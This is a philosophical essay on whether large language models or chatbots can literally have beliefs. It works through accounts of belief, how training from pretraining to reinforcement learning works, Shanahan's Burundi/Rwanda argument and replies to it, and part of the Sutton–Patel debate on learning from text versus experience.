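# Do language models believe anything? Why the word "belief" fits them badly

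## Ordinary belief and next-token prediction

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to estimate what is likely to come next in a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Users casually say that a chatbot "knows" the date of a battle, "thinks" a plan will work or "believes" something false. Philosophers disagree about whether these verbs apply to a chatbot in the same sense as to a person, in some less demanding sense, or only as a manner of speaking. They disagree both about what belief is and about what these systems do.

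When we say that a neighbour believes the shop is shut, we expect the belief to affect what she does, infers and says. If she wants milk, she will borrow some or go without rather than walk to the shop. She will conclude, without being told, that she cannot collect her parcel there this evening. If a friend asks whether the shop is open, she will say no, unless she has a reason to mislead the friend. If she then passes the shop and sees people coming out with full bags, she will drop the belief, along with her conclusion about the parcel. She may also have been wrong from the start. If she had only wished that the shop were shut, she would have been disappointed that it was open, but she would not have made a mistake.

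The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives much the same list in general terms. Perception and inference typically cause beliefs, which typically cause assertions and, in combination with desires, intentions to act. No behaviour follows from a belief by itself. A neighbour who believes the shop is shut will still go there if she has arranged to meet someone outside it.

To believe something, in the sense used here, is to take it to be true. Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk. The word does not imply religious faith, or the doubt it expresses in "I believe so". Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and express it as a probability between 0 and 1. For example, someone might have a credence of 0.9 that a shop is shut.

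Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. We easily overlook how well it works. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* reproduces a passage in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor imagines a stranger phoning from Arizona to invite him to lecture the following Tuesday. Fodor answers that he will be on the 3 p.m. flight. Days later and thousands of miles away, both men are at the airport. A short phone call and some assumptions about what each man wants and believes were enough to predict where they would be.

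The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) separates "heavy-duty" from "light-duty" readings of everyday explanations that cite beliefs. On a heavy-duty reading, someone who says a neighbour stayed at home because of a belief is claiming that something inside her caused her to stay. On a light-duty reading, the speaker is pointing to a pattern in what she does and leaving the causes to science. The word "because" is compatible with both readings, since, as Schwitzgebel observes in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, a glass can break because it was fragile even though fragility is not a hidden part of the glass.

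### Three accounts of belief

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an inner state that represents it and plays the right causal role. Fodor took these states to be sentences in an inner "language of thought" and thinking to be computation over them. For example, someone who has one inner sentence meaning that if John ran then Mary swam, and another meaning that John ran, comes to have a third meaning that Mary swam, because of the form of the first two. The causal role matters because a person who only fears or imagines that the shop is shut also represents it as shut. A belief must be available for drawing conclusions and choosing what to do.

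Dispositionalists identify belief with a pattern of actual and potential reactions. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, gives the example of believing there is beer in the fridge. You believe this if you tend to go to the fridge when you want a beer, say yes when someone asks whether there is any, and feel surprised if you find none, whatever machinery underlies these tendencies. The pattern includes feelings and inferences as well as outward acts. Because someone can have only part of it, a person can fit the pattern to a greater or lesser degree, as with extraversion. Schwitzgebel could once recall a college acquaintance's surname at will, later could only pick it out from a list, and eventually forgot it altogether, but there was no particular moment at which the belief disappeared.

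Interpretationists also look to behaviour, but from the position of an observer trying to make sense of it. On their view, a system has the beliefs that best explain and predict its behaviour when it is treated as a rational agent. Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. The observer assumes the system has beliefs and desires, and works out what a rational agent with them would do.

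Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the idea with a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but the best machines were already too complicated for either method. The opponent could instead ask which move would be most rational, given the aim of winning and the machine's information about the board. Dennett meant that the machine uses this information, whereas someone who owns an encyclopedia in a language they cannot read possesses its contents only in a feeble sense. In 1971 Dennett declined to say that the chess computer really has beliefs, since the predictions are the same whatever one calls its states. In 1987 he went further, stating that anything this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in Frankish, 2024, *What are large language models doing?*).

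The three accounts rarely differ about what a human adult believes. If someone is disposed to act as if a shop is shut, others can predict their behavior by assuming they believe it is, and presumably something in their brain represents the shop as shut. An unfamiliar system may have some of these features without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on belief describes Rudolfo, a hypothetical alien of unknown constitution who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. If he files returns on time and argues sensibly about field goals, dispositionalists and interpretationists can credit him with beliefs about tax and football on that basis. A strict representationalist would have to examine his internal workings first, and might find nothing that qualified as a belief.

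The opposite case is also possible. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a system could have internal states that represent the world while its behaviour was too disorganised to count as pursuing any goal. An interpretationist would then deny that the system had beliefs, while a representationalist would ask whether those states had the right effects.

People who define belief in terms of dispositions can differ over which dispositions it requires. If belief requires dispositions to move a body, then, as Schwitzgebel notes, a robot might have beliefs but a purely text-based model never could, whereas the model might qualify if dispositions to use language are enough. Schwitzgebel also thinks conscious experience matters, so a system without any would be at best a borderline believer. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree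 about whether it believes that Paris is in France. This is a reason to be wary of arguments that infer whether a model has beliefs solely from a description of how it works.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form a probability distribution over next tokens. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, the model assigns some probability to "mat" after "The cat sat on the", and also some, though presumably very little, to "banana" and "aardvark".

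To compute these probabilities, the network first turns each token into a long list of numbers, then revises the lists over many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention uses information from earlier tokens to change the lists for later ones, so the list for "sat" can come to reflect that a cat did the sitting. After the final layer, the last token's list determines the probabilities for the next token. To produce text, a program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again.

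The network begins with arbitrary settings and its first guesses are worthless. Training improves them by means of a loss, a number that measures how badly a guess turned out. For next-token prediction the loss on a single token is

−ln p(next token | text so far)

where ln is the natural logarithm and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next in the training text. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris". If the model, after "The capital of France is", gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If it gave "Paris" only 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Certainty would have cost nothing, and a probability of 0.01 would have cost 4.61. After each batch of text an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the many numerical settings that govern its computation, by a small amount in whatever direction lowers the loss.

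It does not follow that the model should always be as confident as possible. Imagine that "The capital of France is" occurs many times in the training text, that "Paris" comes next in eight cases out of ten, and that in the other two the sentence goes on in some other way, say "a city on the Seine". Call the probability the model gives to "Paris" q, and lump the alternatives together. The average loss is then

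−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The average loss is 0.50 when q is 0.8. It rises to 0.93 when q is 0.99 and to 0.69 when q is 0.5. A model has the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

A probability of 0.8 for the token "Paris" is not a credence of 0.8 that Paris is the capital of France. The other 0.2 is spread over different ways of continuing the sentence, none of which casts doubt on the fact. Millière and Buckner's survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Keeling and Street that this difference makes it intractable to infer a model's credences in propositions from its probabilities for words.

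Training also scores a model on how well it predicts the text, whether or not the text is true. If a passage in the training data gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model that predicts "Sydney" there has a lower loss than one that predicts "Canberra". Goldstein and Levinstein therefore grant that this kind of training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth. They add that representing the world could still be an efficient way to predict text, since a model that had learned some physics would be better at predicting the next word in a physics textbook. Researchers can't tell from the loss formula whether networks do learn such representations, so they have to study the trained networks.

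### From base model to dialogue agent

Training on text in this way is called pretraining, and it uses trillions of words from websites, books and other sources. This produces a base model, a network that only maps a text to probabilities for the next token. Millière and Buckner describe it as a "highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Given a question about the capital of France, a base model may continue with the answer. It may equally continue with a question about the capital of Spain, because quiz sheets list questions one after another.

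Developers then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on example conversations where a good reply follows each request. The network picks up the format and manner of an assistant, and text that looks like a helpful answer becomes the probable continuation of text that looks like a question.

The next stage, reinforcement learning, makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward and less likely when they do not. In the best-known version, the model writes several replies to the same request, people rank them, and training shifts the network towards the kind of reply that ranks higher. Another AI system can also do the ranking. Pretraining compared the model's guesses with text somebody else had written, whereas the reward depends on what the model writes, and this changes what it can learn.

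The leading chatbots of 2026 have gone through all of these stages. "Next-token predictor" correctly describes what the first stage trains. It also describes the form of the output at every stage, since the network still produces a probability for each possible next token even after reinforcement learning. But it is wrong as a description of the whole training. By the end, the probabilities need not predict any existing text. They determine what the system will write, and training has shaped them partly by how well earlier replies scored.

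Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to argue that language models only predict tokens, because that is how their training began, and so cannot reason or do anything similar. They find two errors in this argument. One is to overlook the later stages of training. The other is to treat the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does, which would be a mistake even for a base model. Their point removes a bad argument against ascribing beliefs to language models without giving an argument in favour. They conclude that questions about what these systems can do often require experiments on the trained models.

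Talk of a language model's beliefs may refer to the network alone or to a dialogue agent. The network takes in text and gives out probabilities for the next token. A dialogue agent is a chatbot built by running a language model, usually one that has been further trained, in a turn-taking loop. A program keeps a transcript of the conversation, with markers showing who wrote what. When the user sends a message, the program adds it to the transcript, passes the transcript to the network, draws tokens one at a time until an end-of-reply marker comes up, shows the result, and waits for the next message. In ordinary use the network's weights do not change during the conversation, and earlier messages affect the reply because they are still in the transcript.

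The distinction matters for all three accounts of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about inner representation are primarily about the network, while questions about dispositions to act are about the chatbot. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, calls the network alone the "bare-bones" model and bases much of his case against ascribing beliefs to it on how it differs from the chatbot. Even "the chatbot" could refer to more than one thing. Frankish asks whether the candidate for belief is the model as a type, such as GPT-4, a copy of it running on a server, or something that lasts only as long as one conversation.

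### Literal and figurative ascription

A person can sensibly say "My watch thinks it is Tuesday" on a Wednesday to mean that the display is a day behind. The speaker doesn't expect the watch to work out which shops are open or to change its mind on seeing a newspaper, and if asked how a watch could think, would reply that the remark was a joke. A literal ascription of belief means the same as it would if said of a person, so this one is figurative.

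Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, draws a similar distinction between "ironic" and "unironic" ascriptions of mental states. An ascription is unironic if the speaker would sincerely stand by it on reflection. Staff who say their boss is worried about sales are speaking unironically, but readers who say what a character in a novel wants are not. Shevlin suspects that many chatbot users would not be sure whether their own ascriptions to chatbots are ironic.

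Whether a speaker means an ascription literally doesn't determine whether it is true. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was conscious. He evidently meant it literally, and even sought a lawyer for the system, but few if any experts agreed. The remark about the watch, by contrast, is figurative but accurately describes the display.

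Some philosophers doubt that there is a firm line to draw. Dennett was willing to treat even a thermostat as a very simple intentional system, as long as no one credited it with thoughts about rooms or boilers. It cannot tell such things from anything else, so at most one could say that it takes something to be too something, not that it takes the room to be too cold. Frankish agrees with him. He argues that to call such talk merely metaphorical, we would have to separate the systems that really have beliefs from those that it is only convenient to treat as having them, and that any place we drew the line would be arbitrary. This seems too quick, because the watch and the neighbour can differ greatly even without a sharp boundary between them. The watch can display the wrong day, but it has nothing comparable to the way her belief combines with her other beliefs, guides what she does and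 gives way to evidence.

A language model is harder to classify than a watch because it produces many of the effects we expect of a belief, at least in text. Schwitzgebel considers it a reasonable extension of common usage to say that ChatGPT "knows" that Paris is the capital of France, but leaves open whether this is literally correct. He offers cautious speakers a new term, "belief*", which doesn't imply conscious experience. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital if it consistently says so when asked, relies on the fact when other answers depend on it, rarely denies it or professes ignorance, and continues to do so unless it meets contrary evidence. He expects that people will eventually drop the asterisk because it is hard to pronounce, and that the meaning of "belief" will have changed by then.

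## Does a chatbot know that Burundi is south of Rwanda?

Alice asks Bob which country is to the south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she puts the same question to BOT, a question-answering system that runs on a language model. BOT also says Burundi. Alice might now reasonably remark that both of them knew. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, made up these two conversations to ask whether "knew" means the same thing in both cases, and concluded that it does not. The argument goes roughly like this:

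1. Bob shares a world with Alice. He means to tell her something about it, and he has ways of checking whether what he says is true.
2. The network inside BOT continues text. Given Alice's question, it produces probabilities for what comes next.
3. Knowing which words are likely to come next is different from knowing which country is south of Rwanda.
4. The network therefore contains knowledge only in the way an encyclopedia does, without knowing anything.
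5. BOT as a whole is at least the sort of thing that could have beliefs, but it has no means of telling whether its answers are true.
6. "BOT knew" is therefore a handy way of speaking, and does not mean what "Bob knew" means.

### Bob, BOT and the encyclopedia

Bob realises that a person asked the question and that his answer will affect what she believes. After many years together, he also has a good idea of what she already knows and why she might be asking. He intends to tell her a fact, and Shanahan calls this his communicative intent. If she doubts him, Bob can look at a map, ask someone who has lived there, or argue it out with her. He has probably never seen the border, and may have learned the fact from a book, much as a language model gets it from text. This doesn't affect Shanahan's point, which is about what anyone needs in order to have beliefs about the world at all, not where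 this one came from.

A program adds hidden text to the start of Alice's question before BOT's network receives it. In Shanahan's example, this text introduces a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent, and gives two sample questions with answers, one about 2 + 2 and one about where Einstein was born. The training data includes many plays and film scripts, where one character's line follows another's, so the most likely continuation is an answer in BOT's voice. Developers now rely more on further training than on samples like these. Shanahan sees no sense in which BOT knows that it is talking to a person.

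Three other prompts are meant to show that this process has little to do with truth. A model will complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". To us these are a historical fact, an event in a novel and some words from a nursery rhyme, but the model does the same thing each time. It calculates which words are likely to follow.

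In this example, a single description fits all three completions, but that doesn't show whether the network treats fact and fiction alike when producing them. A child who fills in the same three blanks on a worksheet is also performing one task, but may know that only Armstrong existed.

Shanahan's better argument is that even if the network knows that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", it knows a fact about English sentences, whereas Bob knows a fact about Africa. Shanahan calls confusing the two a "profound category mistake". Someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" in the nursery rhyme, even though the words "twinkle, twinkle, little" don't state a fact that anyone could know.

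The two kinds of knowledge are different, but a system could have both. Someone who knows the map of Africa can complete the sentence about Rwanda without having read it before, and a network might similarly get better at predicting sentences by learning to represent what they describe. Shanahan considers this possibility and replies that no mechanism inside the network can in itself be sensitive to whether the network's sentences are true, because the network has no access to anything outside the text to check them against.

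In comparing a language model to an encyclopedia, Shanahan accepts that the model "encodes" or "stores" knowledge, including knowledge of how everyday life works that no encyclopedia records. But if Alice said that Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda, we would take it as a figure of speech. A reader has to find the encyclopedia's entry on Rwanda and work out what follows from it. A current chatbot can put several facts together itself, for example to answer which border a driver will reach by heading south from Kigali, Rwanda's capital. In this respect a chatbot falls somewhere between the encyclopedia and Bob.

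Shanahan also treats the network and the chatbot differently. He thinks it makes no sense to ascribe beliefs to the network alone. It makes sense to ask whether BOT has beliefs, but he answers no, because BOT cannot use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways that people do. People settle disagreements by consulting a world they share, and BOT does not live in that world. BOT is a simple system, though, and Shanahan allows that one able to look things up or move about would come closer to having beliefs.

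The argument does not apply as easily to reasoning. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever these words mean. A system can draw that conclusion without any access to squirgles. Shanahan therefore finds it harder to say whether language models reason than whether they believe.

Shanahan argues that we are not asking a chatbot for its opinion even after further training, when it no longer simply imitates the text it was first trained on. His example is an imaginary politician, Boris Frump, whom some people love and others hate. A base model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with either a compliment or a crude insult. If human raters then reward neutral replies, it will say something like "a well-known politician". According to Shanahan, we are now asking the model which likely words users and raters would most approve of. That seems right for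 this case, because people can approve of a reply for reasons that have little to do with its truth. The description fits less naturally when the reward depends on whether an answer is correct.

### A claim about how to use a word

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, a short note from November 2024, Shanahan explains that it was shorthand to say that language models do not literally have beliefs. He meant that "belief" is not always an appropriate word for what lies behind a model's statement, even where it would be appropriate if a person had said the same thing. Some readers had taken him to mean that a chatbot is only a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. He rejects this reading and regrets the sentences that invited it.

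In the note, Shanahan places this in the spirit of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, which examines how people use words in the activities where those words belong. He dislikes philosophical claims about what something "is" or "is not" when they are meant to reveal its hidden nature. He had already made the same point about the word "really" in a footnote to the 2022 paper. To ask whether a system really has beliefs is to ask whether we would still want to use the word "belief" after learning more about the system.

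On this view, the word "belief" applies primarily to people and other animals, who find things out and then act differently, as when someone checks whether a pot has water in it. The network alone is least like them because it is passive, a function from text to probabilities. A chatbot at least does something. Shanahan is willing to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "knows you're a computer scientist", which is easier than saying that its weights dispose it to produce one string of text when given another. He denies only that the word applies in its full sense, without caveats.

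The 2022 paper ends by calling these systems "exotic, mind-like entities". They are mind-like because talking to one can feel like talking to a thinking creature. In *Large Language Models*, an overview of his own work, Shanahan explains that they are exotic because they fundamentally predict tokens, whereas humans and other animals perceive and act among objects in a three-dimensional world. A model also doesn't resemble any particular person, since it has learned from text by an enormous number of people. It can draw on expertise in many fields and still fail at something most people find easy. Shanahan suggests that living with such entities might eventually change how we use "believes" or lead us to invent other words.

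This reading makes the argument more modest and more plausible, but it leaves out the original paper's claim that nothing inside a network can be sensitive to truth. That claim may be false, and we can't settle it by deciding how to use the word "belief", because it is about networks themselves.

Appealing to ordinary use is also difficult because so many people ordinarily say that chatbots know things. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) treats this habit as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, about what our concept of belief covers. Shanahan could reply that people also say their phone thinks they are in the car park. He considers such remarks harmless because nobody takes them seriously enough to ask a watch to get it right next time. But people do ask this of chatbots, and within a conversation it often works. So by Shanahan's own test, talk of a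 chatbot's beliefs already differs from talk of a watch's.

### Would its beliefs be about tokens?

Shanahan takes no position on whether a model's words mean anything, but in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) hold that BOT's sentence about Burundi has no meaning. If they are right, BOT has not told Alice anything, true or false.

They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, but most of us would judge that she said something false, which suggests that what she had in mind settled what "bat" meant. Such intentions can be implicit, as when a child uses a word correctly without being able to say what it means.

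According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, language models lack even implicit attitudes of the right kind. If a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about the statistical correlations between tokens in its training data. On this view, BOT might have beliefs about the word "Burundi" (or about the fragments a tokeniser splits it into), but not about the country.

The case for this rests on how the models work. The program that divides text into tokens selects frequent strings of characters, whether or not they mean anything. In English, these will probably include "ee" but not "aa". The program then gives each token a number, and "bat" gets the same one whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. Developers can also train the same kind of network on images, brain scans or proteins, so nothing in its design identifies its input as language. Those who make this case also say that training,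 from start to finish, teaches the network to predict tokens.

They contrast this with asking Sita how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. She understands which places the names refer to. She remembers that the F train from Roosevelt Avenue stops at West 4th Street, near the university, and she says so because she wants to help. A model given the same question calculates how likely various tokens are to come next, and may print the same directions without any memories of Jackson Heights.

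Even if all this is right, Alice can still learn geography from BOT. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare its output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out a sentence. A passer-by will read the trail as though someone had written it, and give it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an "ersatz" meaning. Reading a chatbot's output with the same pretence often leads us to true beliefs.

Several of their reasons are weak. A model starts with the same list of numbers for "bat" in every sentence, but attention then revises the list, so it can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) pointed to evidence that models represent words in ways that depend on context and capture relations between concepts much as people judge them. Replying to Shanahan, they used the prompt "The capital city of the Netherlands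 is" as an example. A network can represent "of the Netherlands" as belonging with "the capital city", although nobody trained it to parse sentences. They add that this doesn't require the network to "really" understand anything.

We also can't infer what a system's beliefs are about from what it was trained to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) compares training to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction. A person doing a sum is not thinking about either. The essay adds that, according to an influential theory in neuroscience, brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input. If training a system to predict something meant that its beliefs could only be about that thing, Bob's beliefs would be about patterns of light and sound, and he could not have one about Burundi. The neuroscience is less settled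 than the essay implies, but the point about evolution doesn't depend on it. Predicting tokens is also only the first stage of the leading chatbots' training.

Even if something in the network responds differently to caves and to cricket, it is harder to explain why it would concern bats and not merely texts that mention bats. Some philosophers answer that a word can refer to something because of its history, whatever its user knows. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example adapted from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano on an unreliable website, where she reads that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, her claim is false, but it is still about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him, because she got the name from people who used it to refer to him. A language model also gets its words from people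 who used them to refer to things.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to go on using it for the same person. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of hearing the name "Napoleon" and deciding to give it to his pet aardvark, in which case he would not be referring to the emperor. They say a model can't have the required intention, but their reasons are the same claims about tokens and training, which do not show that the network's internal states can only be about tokens.

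### "Just" a next-token predictor

Part of the dispute is over whether language models "just" predict the next token. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, quote Shanahan's 2022 argument as an example of the view they oppose. They imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The first can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not about how to whisk an egg. Both models predict tokens, so next-token prediction cannot explain why they differ. To explain the difference, we have to describe what each has learned about the connections among its tokens.

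They also ask why anyone who favours the most basic description would stop at tokens. A stricter sceptic could say that a language model only multiplies numbers. The natural objection is that developers adjusted those numbers so that the model would predict text, which makes it a text predictor too. But developers then trained it further to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning it is now also a question answerer.

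Two household products illustrate the idea. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little sign that the company reworked the basic product for that purpose. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber therefore say that Play-Doh is a toy but WD-40 is not a lubricant. A chatbot is like Play-Doh, because its makers have changed it to suit its new use.

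They also argue, by comparison with biology, that an account of how a model assembles sentences token by token can leave out the larger structure that makes those sentences sensible answers. A gene can spread by making extra copies of itself while damaging the genome it belongs to. Some biologists once hoped to explain evolution entirely through competition between genes, but we miss this conflict if we look only at genes.

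All this is a good reason to drop "just", but it isn't enough to support Alice's remark. A railway timetable's function is to tell passengers when trains leave, and it has no beliefs. BOT could likewise have the function of answering geography questions without believing its answers. Shanahan cites this paper in his clarification and concedes that it would have been better to say that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, rather than "reduced to" it.

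### Is belief superfluous?

*Deflating Deflationism* distinguishes two kinds of argument that sceptics often treat as one. In a superfluity argument, something other than belief already explains what BOT says, so there is no need to suppose that it believes anything. In an exclusion argument, BOT lacks something that belief requires, so belief could not be the explanation however well BOT performed. Either kind of argument may appeal to how the system was trained or to how it works now.

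A superfluity argument works only if the alternative explanation is incompatible with the one that mentions belief and is also the better of the two.

Next-token prediction doesn't obviously meet the first condition. We can explain Bob's answer by what went on in his neurons and also by what he believes, and few people think the first explanation makes the second false. Anyone who thinks that explaining BOT's answer by next-token prediction does make an explanation by belief false needs either to say how BOT differs from Bob or to deny that Bob has beliefs too.

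Shevlin makes a similar point in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, using the cognitive scientist David Marr's three levels for describing an information-processing system. Take the way people detect temperature. The computational level covers what the system is for, such as telling whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, which here compares the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure, from nerves in the skin to regions of the brain. All three descriptions are true at once. Shevlin puts next-token prediction at the computational level and the multiplication of matrices (large tables of numbers) at the algorithmic level. He argues that neither description shows that a further, psychological one would be wrong.

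Marr's levels alone do not show that BOT believes anything. A pocket calculator also has a purpose, a procedure and circuits, but we do not conclude that it believes its sums. To judge whether a psychological description of BOT is useful, we need to see what it explains.

This brings us to the second condition. Sceptics usually prefer the explanation without beliefs because it is simpler, but Grzankowski and colleagues note that simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. If BOT believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, we should expect it to name Rwanda when we ask what lies north of Burundi, to object to a map that swaps the two, and to send a southbound driver the right way. "It predicts the next token" gives us no such expectations, because it is compatible with BOT getting all of these right or all of them wrong.

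A more specific alternative to belief is that BOT has merely memorised a sentence. If so, it should fail when we reword the question or make it use the fact in an unfamiliar way. A few failures would not settle the matter, though, because people sometimes fail to use knowledge they have. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they often answer "two", even if they know that Noah built it. The superfluity argument thus becomes an ordinary question about which hypothesis best fits a model's successes and mistakes.

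Shevlin discusses another version that appealing to Marr's levels does not answer. Chatbots sometimes say that they are happy or sad. They learned from text in which people constantly say such things, which seems to explain the words without any happiness or sadness. This explanation is about how the chatbot came to speak that way, so it is not a description of the same process at another level. It also doesn't apply equally to people, who learn to talk about feelings in a very different way. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that a model's training may well be a genuine rival explanation for its reports of conscious experience.

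BOT says that Burundi is south of Rwanda because that statement appeared in many texts, but this is only weak evidence against its believing it. BOT could equally have come to believe it from those texts, just as Bob may have come to believe it from a book. The same explanation casts more doubt on BOT's statements about itself. If BOT had said "I think it's Burundi", as Bob did, the words "I think" would have been poor evidence that it thought anything. We would learn more from how it used the fact elsewhere.

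### Does something rule belief out?

None of these replies answers an exclusion argument. Someone who thinks belief requires a certain kind of past, or a certain ability, can agree that beliefs would explain BOT's behavior well and still deny that BOT has any.

Emily Bender and her colleagues, who coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models, argued that a model produces text without communicative intent or a model of the reader's mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. *Deflating Deflationism* offers two replies. First, a model may have learned to represent what readers think and want, especially from training on people's preferences. Second, even if its history is as different from ours as Bender and her colleagues claim, cognitive science is too young for anyone to be confident about what history a mind needs. The Play-Doh comparison helps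 with the first reply, since a chatbot's training continues after it has learned to predict text.

Shanahan also argues by exclusion, but the argument depends little on how a model was made. The 2022 paper imagines training a model from nothing by having an astronomical number of raters reward random strings that happen to resemble language. After an extremely long time, the result would be much like a conventional model. Shanahan concludes that the finished product matters more than the process that made it. The objection to BOT is that it cannot check its answers now, which is clearly true of such a simple system. The only way to resist the argument is to deny that belief requires the ability to check.

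There is some reason to deny that belief requires being able to check facts against the world. If an accident left Bob conscious but unable to see, hear, feel or move, he could no longer check anything about Rwanda, but he surely wouldn't stop believing that Burundi is to the south. Shanahan could reply that Bob formed his beliefs when he could check things, but then his past would matter more than the thought experiment about raters suggests. BOT is also not entirely cut off from the world, since it may change its answer if Alice types that her atlas shows something different. Bob, too, learns most of his geography by being told, and it isn't obvious why a typed message should count as evidence for him and not for BOT. One difference is that Bob can then find out whether Alice misread the atlas.

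Grzankowski and colleagues try to avoid deciding exactly what human belief requires. Suppose a model has an inner state that represents Burundi as south of Rwanda and plays the causal role that Fodor assigned to belief. They would call this state an "F-belief", a real mental state even if human belief involves more. Their paper leaves open whether any model has such states.

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro asks anyone who denies that a machine is intelligent to say in advance what evidence would change their mind, and suspects that some people who dismiss language models as next-token predictors could not. Shanahan can name such evidence, because he thinks a system that found things out for itself and adjusted what it said and did accordingly would have a better claim to beliefs than BOT. It is less clear what would satisfy Hattiangadi and Schoubye. Even a sensible conversation would not,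 because they would attribute its apparent meaning to the reader. They would need evidence from inside the network that some of its states represent places and animals, not only the tokens people use to write about them.

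## Learning from text and learning from consequences

Shanahan objected that BOT cannot check its answers. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning and received the 2024 Turing Award, objects to how language models learn. He thinks that people and other animals learn by doing things and seeing what happens, whereas a language model learns from examples of what people have said. He defended this view against the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*.

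They mostly argued about intelligence, but each thing Sutton says language models lack is something that belief ordinarily involves. A belief guides action towards some goal, it can be wrong, and it usually changes when events contradict it. According to Sutton, a language model has no goal, has no ground truth (nothing that makes one answer right and another wrong), and doesn't change when something unexpected happens.

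### Goals, ground truth and surprise

When Sutton said that language models have no goals, Patel suggested that next-token prediction was their goal. Sutton replied that this is not a real goal, because predicting tokens doesn't affect which tokens come. Patel granted that it is not a goal about the outside world, but he pointed to a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He considered mathematics a special case, though, because a system can compute what follows from mathematical assumptions but has to learn from experience what happens in the physical world.

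Sutton also argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a system can compare what it expected with what it got. A chatbot in ordinary use receives no such signal after it responds. Patel wanted to treat what a model learns from text as a prior, a first guess that later experience can improve. Sutton answered that a first guess about the truth makes sense only if there is some truth to compare it with.

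This confuses whether a statement is false with whether anything in the model's training counts against it. If a chatbot says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and its words have their usual meanings, it has said something false in either case. Sutton's stronger point is that text prediction provides no standard by which "Sydney" is a mistake when the text says "Sydney".

Patel noted that one can ask a model what a user is likely to reply. Sutton said that the model's answer would not be a prediction in a substantive sense, because an unexpected reply would not change the model. Patel asked whether next-token prediction wasn't exactly this, a prediction followed by an adjustment. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds. This is not quite right about pretraining, because interviews, plays and message boards contain both sides of a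 conversation. A base model therefore learns to predict replies as well as remarks, and an unexpected reply does change its weights. His point does hold for a chatbot in use, whose weights normally don't change after a surprising message.

### One question, two kinds of training

About a week later, Patel denied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that learning by imitation and learning by reward are different in kind. Reinforcement learning divides experience into episodes, such as games of chess, and rewards what happens in them. Patel described imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The model guesses the next token and receives more reward the better it predicted the actual one.

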